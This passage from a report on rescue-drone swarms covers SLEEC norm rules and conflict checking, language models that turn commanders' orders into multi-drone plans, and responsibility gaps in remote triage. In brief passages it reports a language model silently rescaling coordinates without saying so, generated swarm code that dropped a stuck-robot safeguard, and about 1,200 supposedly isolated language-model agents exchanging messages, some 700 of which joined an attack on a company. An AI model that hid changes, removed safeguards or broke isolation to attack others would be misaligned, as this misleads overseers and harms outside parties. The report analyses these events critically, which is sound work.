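A SLEEC rule has the form "when trigger then response, unless exception". The trigger is an event, such as the camera starting, and may come with a condition on something the drone can measure, such as the temperature. The response is an event that must happen within a time limit, or must not happen for a stated time. An exception cancels the response or replaces it with another, and can have exceptions of its own. A rule can also use "otherwise" to give a fallback if the response doesn't happen in time. In plain English, the drone's rules are:

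- **Rule 1:** when the camera starts and a person is nearby, sound the alarm.
- **Rule 2:** when the camera starts and a person is nearby, sound the alarm within 2 seconds.
- **Rule 3:** when the alarm sounds, do not go home for 5 minutes.
- **Rule 4:** when the camera starts, sound the alarm, unless a person is nearby, in which case go home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees.
- **Rule A:** when the battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees, go home within 1 minute.

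Rule 4 is hard to read because the last exception that applies overrides the earlier ones. At 20 degrees, the drone sounds the alarm if nobody is nearby and goes home if somebody is. Above 35 degrees, the rule requires nothing. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) argues that "unless" leads to logical inconsistencies and replaces it with "if, then, else". Rule 4 would then read: if the temperature is above 35 degrees, do nothing; else if a person is nearby, go home; else sound the alarm.

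### Who supplies the content

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mixed group of people can turn a principle into a rule. The group starts with a principle such as human autonomy, chooses something observable to stand for it, such as a person's assent, and matches that to something the machine can do, such as recognise speech. The group then writes the rule and looks for circumstances in which it shouldn't apply.

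A lawyer might point out that the drone films people who never agreed to it. An ethicist might ask when a casualty's safety outweighs their privacy, and a firefighter would know which pictures a crew needs before it enters the building. Together they might write "when a person appears in the video, blur their face, unless the person needs rescue". To follow this norm, the drone has to recognise when somebody needs rescue, so the engineers must add that ability or the group must write a different exception.

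### Five faults

L is the set of all behaviours that obey every rule, where a behaviour is a timed record of events and measurements. The tools check for the following faults, and the drone's rules are short enough to illustrate all of them.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | No behaviour in L ever triggers the rule, because triggering it always breaks some rule | Adding "when the alarm sounds, go home within 1 minute" to Rule 3 |
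| Situational conflict | The drone has broken no rule so far, but a rule now applies and every way of continuing breaks one | The alarm sounds at minute 0 and the battery becomes critical at minute 2 in cool air. Rule A requires the drone to leave by minute 3, and Rule 3 forbids it until minute 5 |
| Redundancy | Deleting the rule leaves L unchanged | Rules 1 and 2 overlap |
| Over-restriction | L contains no behaviour that achieves something the system is for | At 20 degrees, the drone can't stay to film for five minutes with a person nearby, because Rule 4 sends it home |
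| Insufficiency | L contains a behaviour that people want to prevent | At 30 degrees, the battery becomes critical and no rule tells the drone to leave |

Rule 1 has no time limit, so whether it or Rule 2 is redundant depends on what the missing limit means. If it means "at once", Rule 1 is stricter and Rule 2 adds nothing. If it means "at some point", Rule 2 is stricter and makes Rule 1 redundant. The rule writers have to decide which meaning they intend before they delete either rule.

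GSSI Robotics also provide a program that applies the rules during a flight, but with Rules 1, 2 and 3 switched off. This removes the conflict between Rules 3 and A and the requirement to stay after an alarm. In a published test step, the camera had started, a person was nearby and the temperature was 10 degrees. The program took about 40 milliseconds to order the drone home without sounding the alarm. On a cold night, the drone could therefore fly home without warning a person outside a burning warehouse.

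### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

One set of tools translates the rules into a timed version of CSP, one of the notations that NASA considered for its spacecraft swarm. A model checker called FDR then checks, for each pair of rules, whether a machine could always obey both and whether obeying one always means obeying the other. Calinescu and colleagues contrast this with LEGOS-SLEEC, which checks all the rules together.

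The difference matters when a rule has a fallback. Consider three made-up rules:

- When the battery is critical, set off for home at once, otherwise land at once.
- When the alarm sounds, do not go home for 5 minutes.
- When a person is underneath, do not land for 5 minutes.

The drone can obey any two of these norms together. When its battery becomes critical, if it can't go home, it can still land, and vice versa. But if the alarm has just sounded and a person is underneath, it can do neither, so checking the norms in pairs would miss the conflict.

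LEGOS-SLEEC translates the rules into logic and checks whether any behaviour satisfies a given formula. To test a rule for redundancy, for example, it searches for a behaviour that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If none exists, the rule is redundant, and the proof shows which clauses of the other rules already cover it. To test for insufficiency, it searches for a behaviour that obeys every rule but includes something people have listed as a concern. Any such behaviour gives the people who wrote the rules a concrete example to discuss.

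Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tried this on nine sets of 15 to 39 rules each, 233 in total. The systems included care robots, a hospital triage system and an agent that protects forests from pests and disease, but not the firefighting drone. The tool took less than a minute per set and found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency. These add up to 68, although the total is 62 in the abstract and 40 in a later paper on the tool, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025).

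No rule conflicted in every situation, probably because the people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand. The conflicts that arose only in certain situations are better evidence that the tool is useful. Each depended on a particular combination of two or three measurements, out of 20 or more, which people can easily miss when reading a list of rules.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about emergencies. First, the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper, though they had no part in developing the method. Second, they were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers, so none brought experience as a firefighter or paramedic. That missing experience matters most for insufficiency, because the tool finds only gaps that correspond to a concern somebody has listed.

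Situational conflicts may also remain when the tool finds no problems. It detects those in which one rule blocks a response that another requires, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover other kinds.

### One casualty, two drones

Suppose a rescue team gives each drone two rules:

- **Battery rule:** when the battery is critical, go home within 1 minute.
- **Watching rule:** when a person is found, do not go home for 10 minutes.

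Here "go home" means to set off for home. Suppose a drone finds a person at minute 0 and its battery becomes critical at minute 4. The battery rule requires it to leave by minute 5, but the watching rule forbids it to leave before minute 10, so it has to break one of them. If the battery had become critical at minute 9.5 instead, the drone could have obeyed both rules by leaving just after minute 10. A test flight with a fresh battery would therefore not have revealed the conflict.

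The team tries to repair the watching rule by adding "unless another drone is watching". A drone on its own still has the original conflict, and two drones can now leave a person unwatched without breaking any rule. Suppose two drones take off together, find the same person at minute 0 and both have critical batteries at minute 4. Each sees the other, so the exception applies to both, and both follow the battery rule and return home by minute 5.

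The timing of the exception makes this worse. In Feng and colleagues' semantics, a drone checks an exception only once, when the trigger occurs, so both drones are free to leave from minute 0. If the second drone's battery lasted until minute 6, it would still leave, even though the first had already gone. If the drones instead checked just before leaving, the second would be alone and face the original conflict again.

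The team wants somebody to be watching at all times until a rescuer arrives. Let *found* be true from when a drone finds the person until a rescuer reaches them, and let $watch_i$ mean that drone i is watching. The requirement is

$$\Box\,\big(found \rightarrow (watch_1 \lor watch_2 \lor \cdots \lor watch_N)\big)$$

This requirement joins its statements about individual drones with "or", so a drone's own state is not enough to determine whether it is free to leave. The alpha swarm's requirement used "and", which gave each robot its own condition to meet.

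To meet the requirement, the drones need a handover rule. A drone may leave only after another has accepted the watch, and the drone that accepts must stay until it hands over. As in the three-room example, this takes a working radio link and a tie-break, such as keeping the drone with more charge. The environment assumptions must also include a charged drone within reach. A replacement that takes six minutes to arrive must get the request at least six minutes before the drone on watch has to leave, so a request sent when the battery is already critical comes too late. The team also has to decide what happens if no replacement exists. DroneResponse's rule for sailors overboard, for example, keeps the drone there until its battery runs out.

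The SLEEC language has no expression for "at least one drone". Engineers could still give each drone's departure its own name, put both drones' rules in one set, and list "person found and nobody watching" as a concern. The insufficiency check could then produce the case in which both drones leave.

### Language models as a source of common sense

The checkers treat the names in a rule as unrelated labels. If the watching rule said "stay with the person for 10 minutes" instead of "do not go home for 10 minutes", a checker would detect no conflict with the battery rule, because nothing specifies that a drone can't stay and go home at the same time.

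Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, use a language model to supply such facts. In one example, a rule mutes notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning. GPT-4 proposed that the two responses contradict each other. For the nine earlier sets of rules, the model proposed 103 relationships, and most reviewers agreed with 53 of them. Adding those 53 exposed 13 new faults. Six of these were rules that conflicted every time they applied, a kind of fault the earlier study had not found. Almost half the proposals did not get this majority, so a person has to review each one before it goes into the check.

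The same paper tested the complete process on two systems, with two pairs of non-engineers. One pair followed a systematic method but checked their 57 rules by hand, and the tool later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. With the tool's help, the pairs wrote 28 rules for one system and 26 for the other, and neither set had any faults left. This took at least twice as long. Four people are too few to show how much of the difference came from the tool.

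People wrote the rules and the repairs in these trials. After Kolyakov and colleagues improved LEGOS-SLEEC's explanations, four users resolved faults faster, but automatic repair suggestions were left to future work. Calinescu and colleagues mention a separate 2025 tool that uses a language model to help people debug rules, but they give no results for it.

A suggested repair would need careful review even if it passed the checker. Deleting the watching rule would remove its conflict with the battery rule. Raising the battery rule's limit to 11 minutes would also remove the conflict, but it might leave the drone without enough charge to get home.

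### Degrees of danger

Rule A treats 24.9 and 25.1 degrees as different situations, which seems arbitrary. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. Their example is a care robot that should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. If an undressed user is highly distressed, the robot should open them anyway.

Each garment has a score. A shirt counts 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so a person wearing both scores 0.9 and counts as dressed if the threshold is 0.8. Someone in one sock and a hat scores 0.23 and counts as undressed. The user can choose the scores and the threshold, which allows for personal and cultural differences. The robot estimates distress from the user's age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate.

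A firefighting drone could similarly combine several signs that a person is in danger. But it must eventually choose between staying and leaving, so it still needs a cutoff. The signs also need to suit the setting, since someone who has just run out of a burning building has a fast heartbeat whether or not they need help.

Fuzzy values don't settle the battery conflict either. Suppose the drone rates its need to return at 0.7 and the person's need for it at 0.6. Comparing those numbers makes sense only if somebody has decided how to weigh battery risk against danger to a person. The original rules required the same decision, but fuzzy values make it harder to see.

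### Recording the value behind a rule

A rule's wording doesn't show why the rule exists. For example, GSSI Robotics' program labels Rule 3 "legal" without naming the law. Someone who wants to shorten the five-minute period would need to know whether the law requires it or an engineer chose it.

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) record values as goals alongside what the system is supposed to do. They record each goal with its source, the principle behind it and the conditions under which it applies. Software then turns the goals into SLEEC rules. When the checker finds a conflict, people can trace it to the values involved.

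The paper applies the method to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. A patient who had agreed to full monitoring could switch to partial monitoring while the system was tracking their vital signs outdoors. One rule then required the tracking to continue and another required it to stop. The conflict was between the patient's autonomy and the system's purpose, so adjusting a time limit would not have adequately resolved it. The paper shows that the method can work on one example but doesn't compare it with writing the rules directly.

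Silva Junior and colleagues also separate "hard" ethics, which nobody may trade away, from "soft" ethics, where people can weigh one value against another. For the drone, "never spray water on a live power line" might be hard and "avoid alarming bystanders" soft. The labels would help a team in a hurry see which rule it can relax. They help less in choosing between the battery and watching rules, because a falling drone and an unwatched casualty can both lead to a death.

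### Can rules replace judgement?

An experienced firefighter might object that no list of rules can capture the judgement emergencies need. Suppose the person the drone has found points towards a smoke-filled room where a child is trapped. The watching rule keeps the drone where it is, while most people would send it to look for the child. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes the general point that what is obviously reasonable to people in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements.

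The usual response is to add an exception, and this often works. Calinescu and colleagues describe a care robot that must call for emergency help within four minutes if it finds a person on the floor, unless the person doesn't assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would never call for help for the people who need it most. The repaired rule applies the exception only to people who respond, for example when the robot asks if they are okay. This rule is clearly better, but the robot must now be able to detect whether someone is responsive.

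The same example shows that a repair can settle a moral question without anyone discussing it. If the person refuses help, the robot must not call for the next four minutes, but another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute. This makes the rules compatible, but the robot then respects a refusal for only one minute even when there is no smoke. An exception for smoke would have resolved the conflict and kept the four-minute ban at all other times.

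Exceptions also multiply, because a system with 18 yes-or-no measurements has 262,144 possible combinations, even ignoring the order of events. Adding the exception "unless the person points to another casualty" would help the trapped child, but the drone would have to recognise the gesture, and a person confused by smoke might point the wrong way. Calinescu and colleagues themselves cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can describe what to do in every conceivable circumstance.

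The nine case studies support the objection, since more than half of the faults were gaps even though people had reviewed the rules carefully. They also support the reply, because the most common repair, once the tool had identified a fault, was to add a rule. On balance the objection seems right about completeness, but it doesn't show that judgement alone would do better. A rule that people agree on calmly beforehand can protect them from a rushed decision. In Melbourne, the pilot had doubts about the wind and launched anyway.

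Rules therefore seem best suited to fixed limits and to defaults for when nobody answers. For a choice between two people in danger, a rule could leave the decision to the commander. For example, when the battery is critical and no other drone can take over, the drone would ask the commander whether to stay, and land close to the person if no answer came within 20 seconds. The firefighters would still have to choose the time limit and the default, but they could do so before the fire.

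Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling a project if its rules can't be made to work, and they consider cancellation a good outcome. That is reasonable for a care robot whose user has other help, but a team developing a rescue drone should also take into account the people who would not be found without it.

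## Drone teams given missions in plain language

Even when people have agreed on norms before a fire, someone still has to tell the drones what to do when they arrive. Researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to turn a commander's spoken or typed order into tasks, plans or code for several robots. The order becomes part of the specification, and the language model fills in what it leaves out.

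### From a spoken order to flight code

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, built such a system for three drones and tested it in simulation. One of their examples is an order that sends two drones to a collapsed building to look for signs of life, while another relays radio messages from high above. The system would process it in six steps:

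1. Speech recognition turns the order into text. The software adds any marks the operator has made on an image, the earlier conversation, and the state of the site and the drones.
2. The language model fills in a form with the type of task, target, priority, constraints and area. Looking for signs of life might become the constraint "use thermal imaging".
3. The model splits the task until each part is simple enough for one drone, then assigns the parts by role. It draws on search tactics, data about the drones and worked examples.
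4. It puts the parts in order. For instance, one drone has to map the obstacles before another searches at low altitude.
5. It writes code for each part and combines the code into one program.
6. The operator sees a summary, the model's reasoning and the code. If the operator rejects the plan, the model makes a new one that treats the correction as a high-priority constraint. No drone flies until the operator approves.

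This order would cause a problem at step 3 because only one drone in the test fleet had an infrared camera. A second drone would have to look for survivors with an ordinary camera or none. Whether that is good enough depends on why the commander asked for two drones, and none of the form's main fields records the reason.

Ten drone operators tried the system at ten randomly generated disaster sites. In every mission, one drone mapped obstacles, one looked for survivors and one relayed radio messages. A mission failed if a drone hit an obstacle, entered a zone of strong wind or broke a limit on height or distance. The complete system succeeded in 94% of missions. It succeeded in 62% without the operator's review, and the language model without its library and worked examples succeeded in 11%.

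Operators who wrote the code by hand succeeded in 87% of missions, compared with 94% for the complete system, but this difference could be due to chance. They took about 22 minutes on average, while the complete system took 8. But few incident commanders would write code during a rescue, so ordinary flight-planning software would have been a fairer comparison.

Without the review, wind zones caused failures in 19% of missions, a badly placed relay in 12% and faulty routes in 7%. The relay's position depends on both of the other drones, which must each stay within 400 metres of it. If they are more than 800 metres apart, no position will work. The disaster zone was 1,000 metres across, so this could happen even when each drone was on a sensible route.

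The review added 32 percentage points. Fixing every relay and route failure would have added only 19, so at least 13 points must have come from avoiding wind. The wind zones appeared at random places after the first minute, which suggests that operators often helped by giving the model new information as well as by finding mistakes in its plans. In one example, an operator who receives a weather alert tells the system to avoid the north-west.

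### Larger teams and more varied orders

In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the language model has less to decide. Experts write the emergency rules in temporal logic, and software uses them to put tasks in order. The model then proposes steps for each task, such as fetching water and spraying it, and a scheduling program chooses the robots. In a test with real robots, the rules put casualties first, then large fires, then small fires and a leaking tank.

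*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single sentence, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". A model marks places to inspect on an old map, and fixed software divides them between the drones. In an earlier version, the language model also wrote the code for this division, and one model changed the scale of the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route.

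Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MultiUAV-Plat*, offer a broader test, with 1,500 written tasks that include searching areas, patrolling and assigning targets.

| Study | Robots | Setting | Success | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 3 drones | Simulation | 94% of missions | Without review: wind, relay position and routes |
| Chen and colleagues | 40 robots of five kinds | Simulated chemical plant | 96% of tasks | One planning failure, in splitting a task into steps |
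| Chen and colleagues | 8 robots | Mock plant, 16 by 14 metres | 100% of tasks | None reported |
| Sautenkov and colleagues | 1 to 5 drones | Simulation | 244 of 255 missions (96%) | No inspection point near the incident (5); drone flew over it but missed it (6) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 to 30 drones | Simulation | 58% of tasks | 29% partly completed; 13% failed every check |

Sautenkov and colleagues count a mission as successful if at least one reported image shows the incident. The commander would receive a median of 37 images per mission, and in a typical wildfire mission about 43% of the images didn't show the fire.

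Variety probably explains much of the lower score in the last row. The high scores come from a few kinds of mission repeated at different sites, and neither Ji's nor Sautenkov's team varied the orders. Even 58% may overstate how well the software would work for a rescue team, which would lack two advantages of the simulator. The simulator signals whether a task is complete, so the software can try again, and it recharges every drone before each new task.

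Language models seem to have particular trouble dividing work among a group of robots. When Chen and colleagues tested systems in which a language model did all the planning, about 40% of the errors came from splitting tasks into steps and 44% from assigning the steps to robots.

There is much less evidence from the field. Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, tested a real drone and ground robots on seven plain-language missions, over distances of up to about a kilometre. Users could change the mission while the robots were working, and the drone could carry messages between robots that had lost radio contact. The system can run several ground robots but doesn't coordinate them, so two could head for the same object, as in the three-room example.

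### "Search the school first, but keep one drone near the crews"

A firefighter would probably understand this order, but a drone team would need to know several other things:

- Which drone stays with the crews? The closest one may have the only thermal camera, which the school search needs.
- How near is near? Thirty metres might suit a drone that watches for falling walls, and 300 metres might be enough for one that relays radio messages.
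- What happens when its battery runs low? It could leave, wait for a replacement, or stay and land beside the crews.
- What happens if the crews split up? The drone could follow one crew, hover between them or call for a second drone.
- Does "first" mean that the drones must finish the school before they look anywhere else, even if they see somebody on a roof across the road?

The software's default behavior may also conflict with the order. In a simulated search in *UAVGENT* (2026), once one drone finds the missing person, all the drones fly there and circle the person. That helps rescuers find the person, but under this order it would take away the drone meant to stay near the crews.

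### Asking the commander

The most direct remedy for ambiguity is to ask the user. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes two earlier methods for robots. KnowNo asks the user when the plan is ambiguous, and CLARA first separates clear commands from ambiguous or impossible ones. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) has a more exact rule. A language model estimates how likely each object is to be the intended target, and the target counts as uncertain if more than one object's likelihood passes a threshold.

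Suppose the map shows two schools, and the model assigns a 60% chance to one being the intended destination and 40% to the other. With a threshold of 30%, the software would prompt the operator to choose, because 40% is above the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, it would send the drones to the likelier school. If a trip to the wrong school wastes five minutes, guessing wastes two minutes on average, while a question might take ten seconds. The threshold should therefore depend on how serious a mistake would be.

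The household robot in *CIRRA* (2026) checks whether an order identifies one action and one place, and offers the user options if the order doesn't. This check would probably catch "near the crews". It would be less likely to catch the battery problem, because the action and place are clear when the commander gives the order and become unclear only later.

Commanders also have little time for questions. *SG-CoT* (2026) suggests that a robot can sometimes ask another robot instead, which would work for facts such as where the crews are. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) says that language models tend to ask safe, generic questions that settle little. "What is the drone near the crews for?" would be a better question than "Can you give more details?", because the answer could settle several points at once. For a radio relay, "near" means within radio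 range of every crew, while a lookout needs a clear view of them.

### Translating the order into logic

A person or program translating the order into formal logic has to choose one meaning. Let $near(d, c)$ mean that drone d is within 100 metres of crew c. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is", $\forall$ means "for every", and $\Box$ means "always", as it did for the alpha swarm. The second half of the order has at least three translations.

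| Formula | Meaning | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| $\exists d\,\Box\,\forall c\;near(d,c)$ | One particular drone stays near all the crews | A battery that lasts the whole mission, and crews that stay together |
| $\Box\,\exists d\,\forall c\;near(d,c)$ | At every moment, some drone is near all the crews | A handover when the battery runs low, and crews that stay together |
| $\Box\,\forall c\,\exists d\;near(d,c)$ | At every moment, every crew has a drone near it | More drones if the crews split up |

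The three formulas contain the same symbols in a different order. They allow the same behaviour while the crews are together and the battery is full. If two crews move more than 200 metres apart, no single drone can be within 100 metres of both, so the last formula would require a second drone to leave the school.

The scaling study by Sautenkov and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this would slow a search. Three drones took about 393 seconds, two took 426 and one took 505. In a team of three, keeping one drone with the crews would therefore add about half a minute, and keeping two there nearly two minutes. The simulations had no wind or battery limits, and the drones spent most of the time flying to the area and back, so keeping drones with the crews would delay a long search inside a school more.

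Translation already works for orders that leave fewer details unspecified. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), software translated an order to search three areas within 60 seconds and avoid all no-fly zones, and a real drone carried it out. The order included the deadline, and the areas and no-fly zones were already on the map.

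A correct plan can still follow from a wrong translation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes this point about its own system: correctness is relative to the translated specification, so people need to inspect the translation too. The emergency rules that Chen and colleagues print include a condition equivalent to

$$\Box\,\big((trapped \lor poisoned)\;\mathcal{U}\;(rescue \land monitor)\big)$$

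where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". The condition has no "if somebody is trapped or poisoned" in front of it. Read literally, it requires that at every moment somebody is in danger or a rescue is under way, so a plant where everyone is safe would violate it. The mistake may exist only in print, since a general formula elsewhere in the paper has the missing "if". But experts wrote the rule, and a commander would be even less likely to spot such a mistake in logical notation.

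### Confirming the plan

Confirmation lets the commander judge a plan without reading logical formulas. Both systems in which it was tested did much better with a person involved. Removing human checks from Chen and colleagues' system cut the average number of finished tasks from 98 to 57.

The commander's workload is less clear. Ji and colleagues' table rates workload at 28 out of 100 with the operator's review and 43 without it, but their discussion reverses the two figures. Chen and colleagues describe their operator's interventions as sparse, yet one person made 140 inputs in an 11-minute simulation, about one every five seconds, which a commander with other duties could not keep up.

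Asking a commander to confirm a plan works only if the plan shows how it fills the gaps in the order. The summary "Drone 3 will stay near the crews" leaves out how near the drone will stay and what it will do if the crews separate, yet a busy commander would probably approve it. A better summary would be: "Drone 3 will stay within 100 metres of Crew A. If the crews separate, it will follow Crew A. Drone 2 will replace it when its battery reaches 30%." The commander can then see that Crew B might be left alone.

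The three methods work best together. The software could prompt for the drone's purpose, translate the answer into a formula it can monitor, and show the commander what the drones will do if the crews separate or a battery runs low.

### One instruction for each agent

An order can lose more of its meaning when software divides it between several language models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026) describes a setup where one model acts as commander and gives a single command to the model flying each drone. A drone that receives only "search the east wing" isn't told that it may have to replace the one near the crews, so the commanding model has to keep track of this for the whole team.

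Simple checks on how a mission is divided among drones can miss mistakes in the overall assignment. In *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a language model assigns wildfire survey points to drones, and software compares the number of points assigned with the number that exist. This catches an extra or missing point, but if the model assigns one point twice and omits another, the totals still match. The software should compare the points themselves.

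New code can also remove a safeguard that the group needs. *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025) describes a swarm that requests a new program from a language model when it gets stuck. In one trial, the new program no longer detected when other robots were stuck, and the swarm left some behind.

The evaluation group METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 language-model agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 joined an attack on an outside company. The instructions given to each agent individually therefore did not determine what the group would do once the agents were no longer isolated.

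The incident can't show how a rescue team would behave, because those agents were taking a computer-security test. Rescue drones have different tasks, are supposed to exchange messages, and usually work in much smaller groups under a commander. Testers could learn more by giving a drone team the order about the school, then separating the crews or draining a battery, and recording how long any crew went without a drone nearby.

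## Who answers when a drone team misses a casualty

Triage means deciding whom to help first when there isn't enough help for everyone. Drones can attempt part of it from the air, for example by estimating a casualty's heart rate from video. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) uses remote triage to show how a mistake involving a sensor, a screen and an organisation's procedures can end up being no one's responsibility. The report comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch research project that develops drone swarms for soldiers and first responders. It reviews other people's research and contains no experiments, so it is better evidence of how a failure could happen than of how often it does.

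### A casualty covered in dust

In Longo's example, the display shows each casualty's category with a confidence score, the operator approves the category, and the log records the approval. Suppose a woman lies unconscious beside a collapsed wall, covered in dust, and a drone films her but can't get a usable pulse reading. In one study that Longo cites, heart-rate estimation from drone video failed on a third of the recordings and had an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute. Movement, lighting, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the results.

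Without a pulse reading, the software relies on movement and body temperature, and labels the woman "no signs of life" with 80% confidence. Suppose its labels are right 95% of the time with a pulse reading and 50% of the time without one. If a third of the readings fail, the labels are right 80% of the time overall. A display that shows 80% for every casualty is accurate on average, but this woman's label has only a 50% chance of being right.

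The operator has 14 other casualties to check and approves the label "no signs of life" within three seconds. Under the rescue service's procedure, crews go first to people with signs of life. They reach the woman two hours later, just after she has died. The log's only line about her records that the operator approved the label at 14:07.

At least eight people or groups shaped that outcome.

| Who | What they did | What might have saved her |
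|---|---|---|
| Sensor engineers | Tested pulse estimates on clean, healthy volunteers | Tests with dust and blood |
| Software engineers | Let the program choose a label without a pulse | A "cannot tell" result |
| Interface designers | Combined all the evidence into one score | A warning that the pulse was missing |
| Buyers | Accepted a figure for average accuracy | A limit on errors when readings fail |
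| Managers | Gave one operator 15 casualties to check | A second operator |
| Authors of the procedure | Put "no signs of life" last, however doubtful the label | A visit to anyone who might be alive |
| Mission commander | Sent the drones over the site once, at speed | A slower second pass |
| Operator | Approved the label | A request for a closer look |

Only the operator appears in the log.

The label itself was also avoidable. Longo describes the Aerial Remote Triage System, a protocol with a violet category for people it would be unethical to classify as dead from a distance. A rescue service could require a crew to visit everyone in that category. DARPA's short triage course had no such option.

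### Four gaps and a crumple zone

Longo lists the excuses that may follow such a death. Quality testers say the system met every requirement, managers say they relied on experts, and operators say the system acted on its own. All of these claims may be true. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the resulting responsibility gap in 2004, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided it into four separate gaps.

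| Gap | What is missing | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone followed accepted practice |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to others | The operator can't tell her family why the software chose that label |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The service can produce only a record of the approval |
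| Active responsibility | Anyone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm | Nobody had the job of checking what happens when a pulse reading fails |

Sometimes there is a culpability gap, because people can die even though everyone acted reasonably. The service can still explain such a death and give someone the job of preventing the next one. In this case, though, someone the log doesn't mention may well be at fault, because a competent reviewer could have noticed that the display hid missing readings.

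An organisation that insists on finding someone to blame will probably blame the operator. Longo uses M. C. Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects everyone else who shaped the outcome, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

Longo cites four conditions for effective human oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. The operator could have rejected the label and meant well, but the display hid the missing pulse, and 14 other casualties left little time to think. The woman therefore got no real second opinion, although the service had a human in the loop to blame.

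### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the main proposal for closing these gaps. Longo presents a version with two conditions, neither of which requires a person to direct every drone. The first, tracking, means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible for it. The second, tracing, means that at least one responsible person or institution understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have and their own part in producing them.

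The system in the example fails both. The label did not account for the dust that had spoiled the pulse reading, or for the commander's reason for using drones, which was to avoid leaving living people behind. A program tuned for average accuracy counts a living person labelled dead the same as any other error.

Attempts to trace responsibility for a missed casualty fail because the engineers know how often pulse readings fail and the commander knows that crews visit casualties marked "no signs of life" last, but neither knows both.

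As worded, the tracing condition is also too easy to satisfy. If an institution counts, and being in a position to understand is enough, a rescue service could claim to meet the condition by having a test report on file that nobody has read. A stricter requirement would name one person who must know the failure rate and the procedure before the drones take off, and who can stop the flight.

### Control or competent participation

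Many accounts of responsibility start from control, because it seems unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor change. By that standard, the operator is probably not responsible for the woman's death.

Longo objects that this standard unrealistically assumes people in a complex system can always intervene deliberately and with full awareness. The report instead adopts the philosopher Maureen Sie's "traffic-participation view". Experienced drivers brake and steer largely by habit, yet other road users reasonably expect them to follow the rules. Similarly, people can be responsible without constant conscious control if they can generally recognise relevant reasons, respond appropriately in their role and answer to others for what they do. Praise, correction and incident reviews help keep them competent.

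On this view, investigators would ask what a competent operator would have done. If trained operators normally request a closer pass when a casualty is covered in dust, this operator bears some responsibility for not doing so. Longo also draws on Sie to distinguish a failure of competence (including overload), a culpable breach of the rules, and a reasonable disagreement with the rules themselves. An operator with 15 casualties to check needs help, while one who approved labels without looking because they were watching football may deserve punishment. An operator who refused to put casualties labelled "no signs of life" last may have been right, in which case the procedure should change.

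The participation view has trouble when the whole practice is bad. If every operator approves labels in three seconds, this operator was as competent as the rest. Longo answers that organisations must maintain the conditions for competent judgement, but someone then needs enough control over displays, staffing and procedures to do that. The view therefore moves much of the requirement for control from the operator to the organisation, which seems the right place for it.

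The two positions are also closer than Longo suggests. The report cites Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven for the demanding view of control, but tracking and tracing come from the same line of work and don't require constant intervention either.

### How much difference each drone made

A team can also miss a casualty because no alert reaches the operator. Suppose four drones fly over the woman and none reports her, in a system that raises an alert only if at least two drones report a person. If just one of them had reported her, there would still have been no alert. A simple test of whether the outcome would have changed if a given drone had reported her therefore shows that no drone made a difference, even though the four together caused the miss.

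Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that avoids this result. An agent's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where k is the fewest other changes needed before this agent's choice becomes decisive. If no set of changes would make it decisive, the degree is 0. In their example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch sides before one more could change the result, so each has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six has degree 1.

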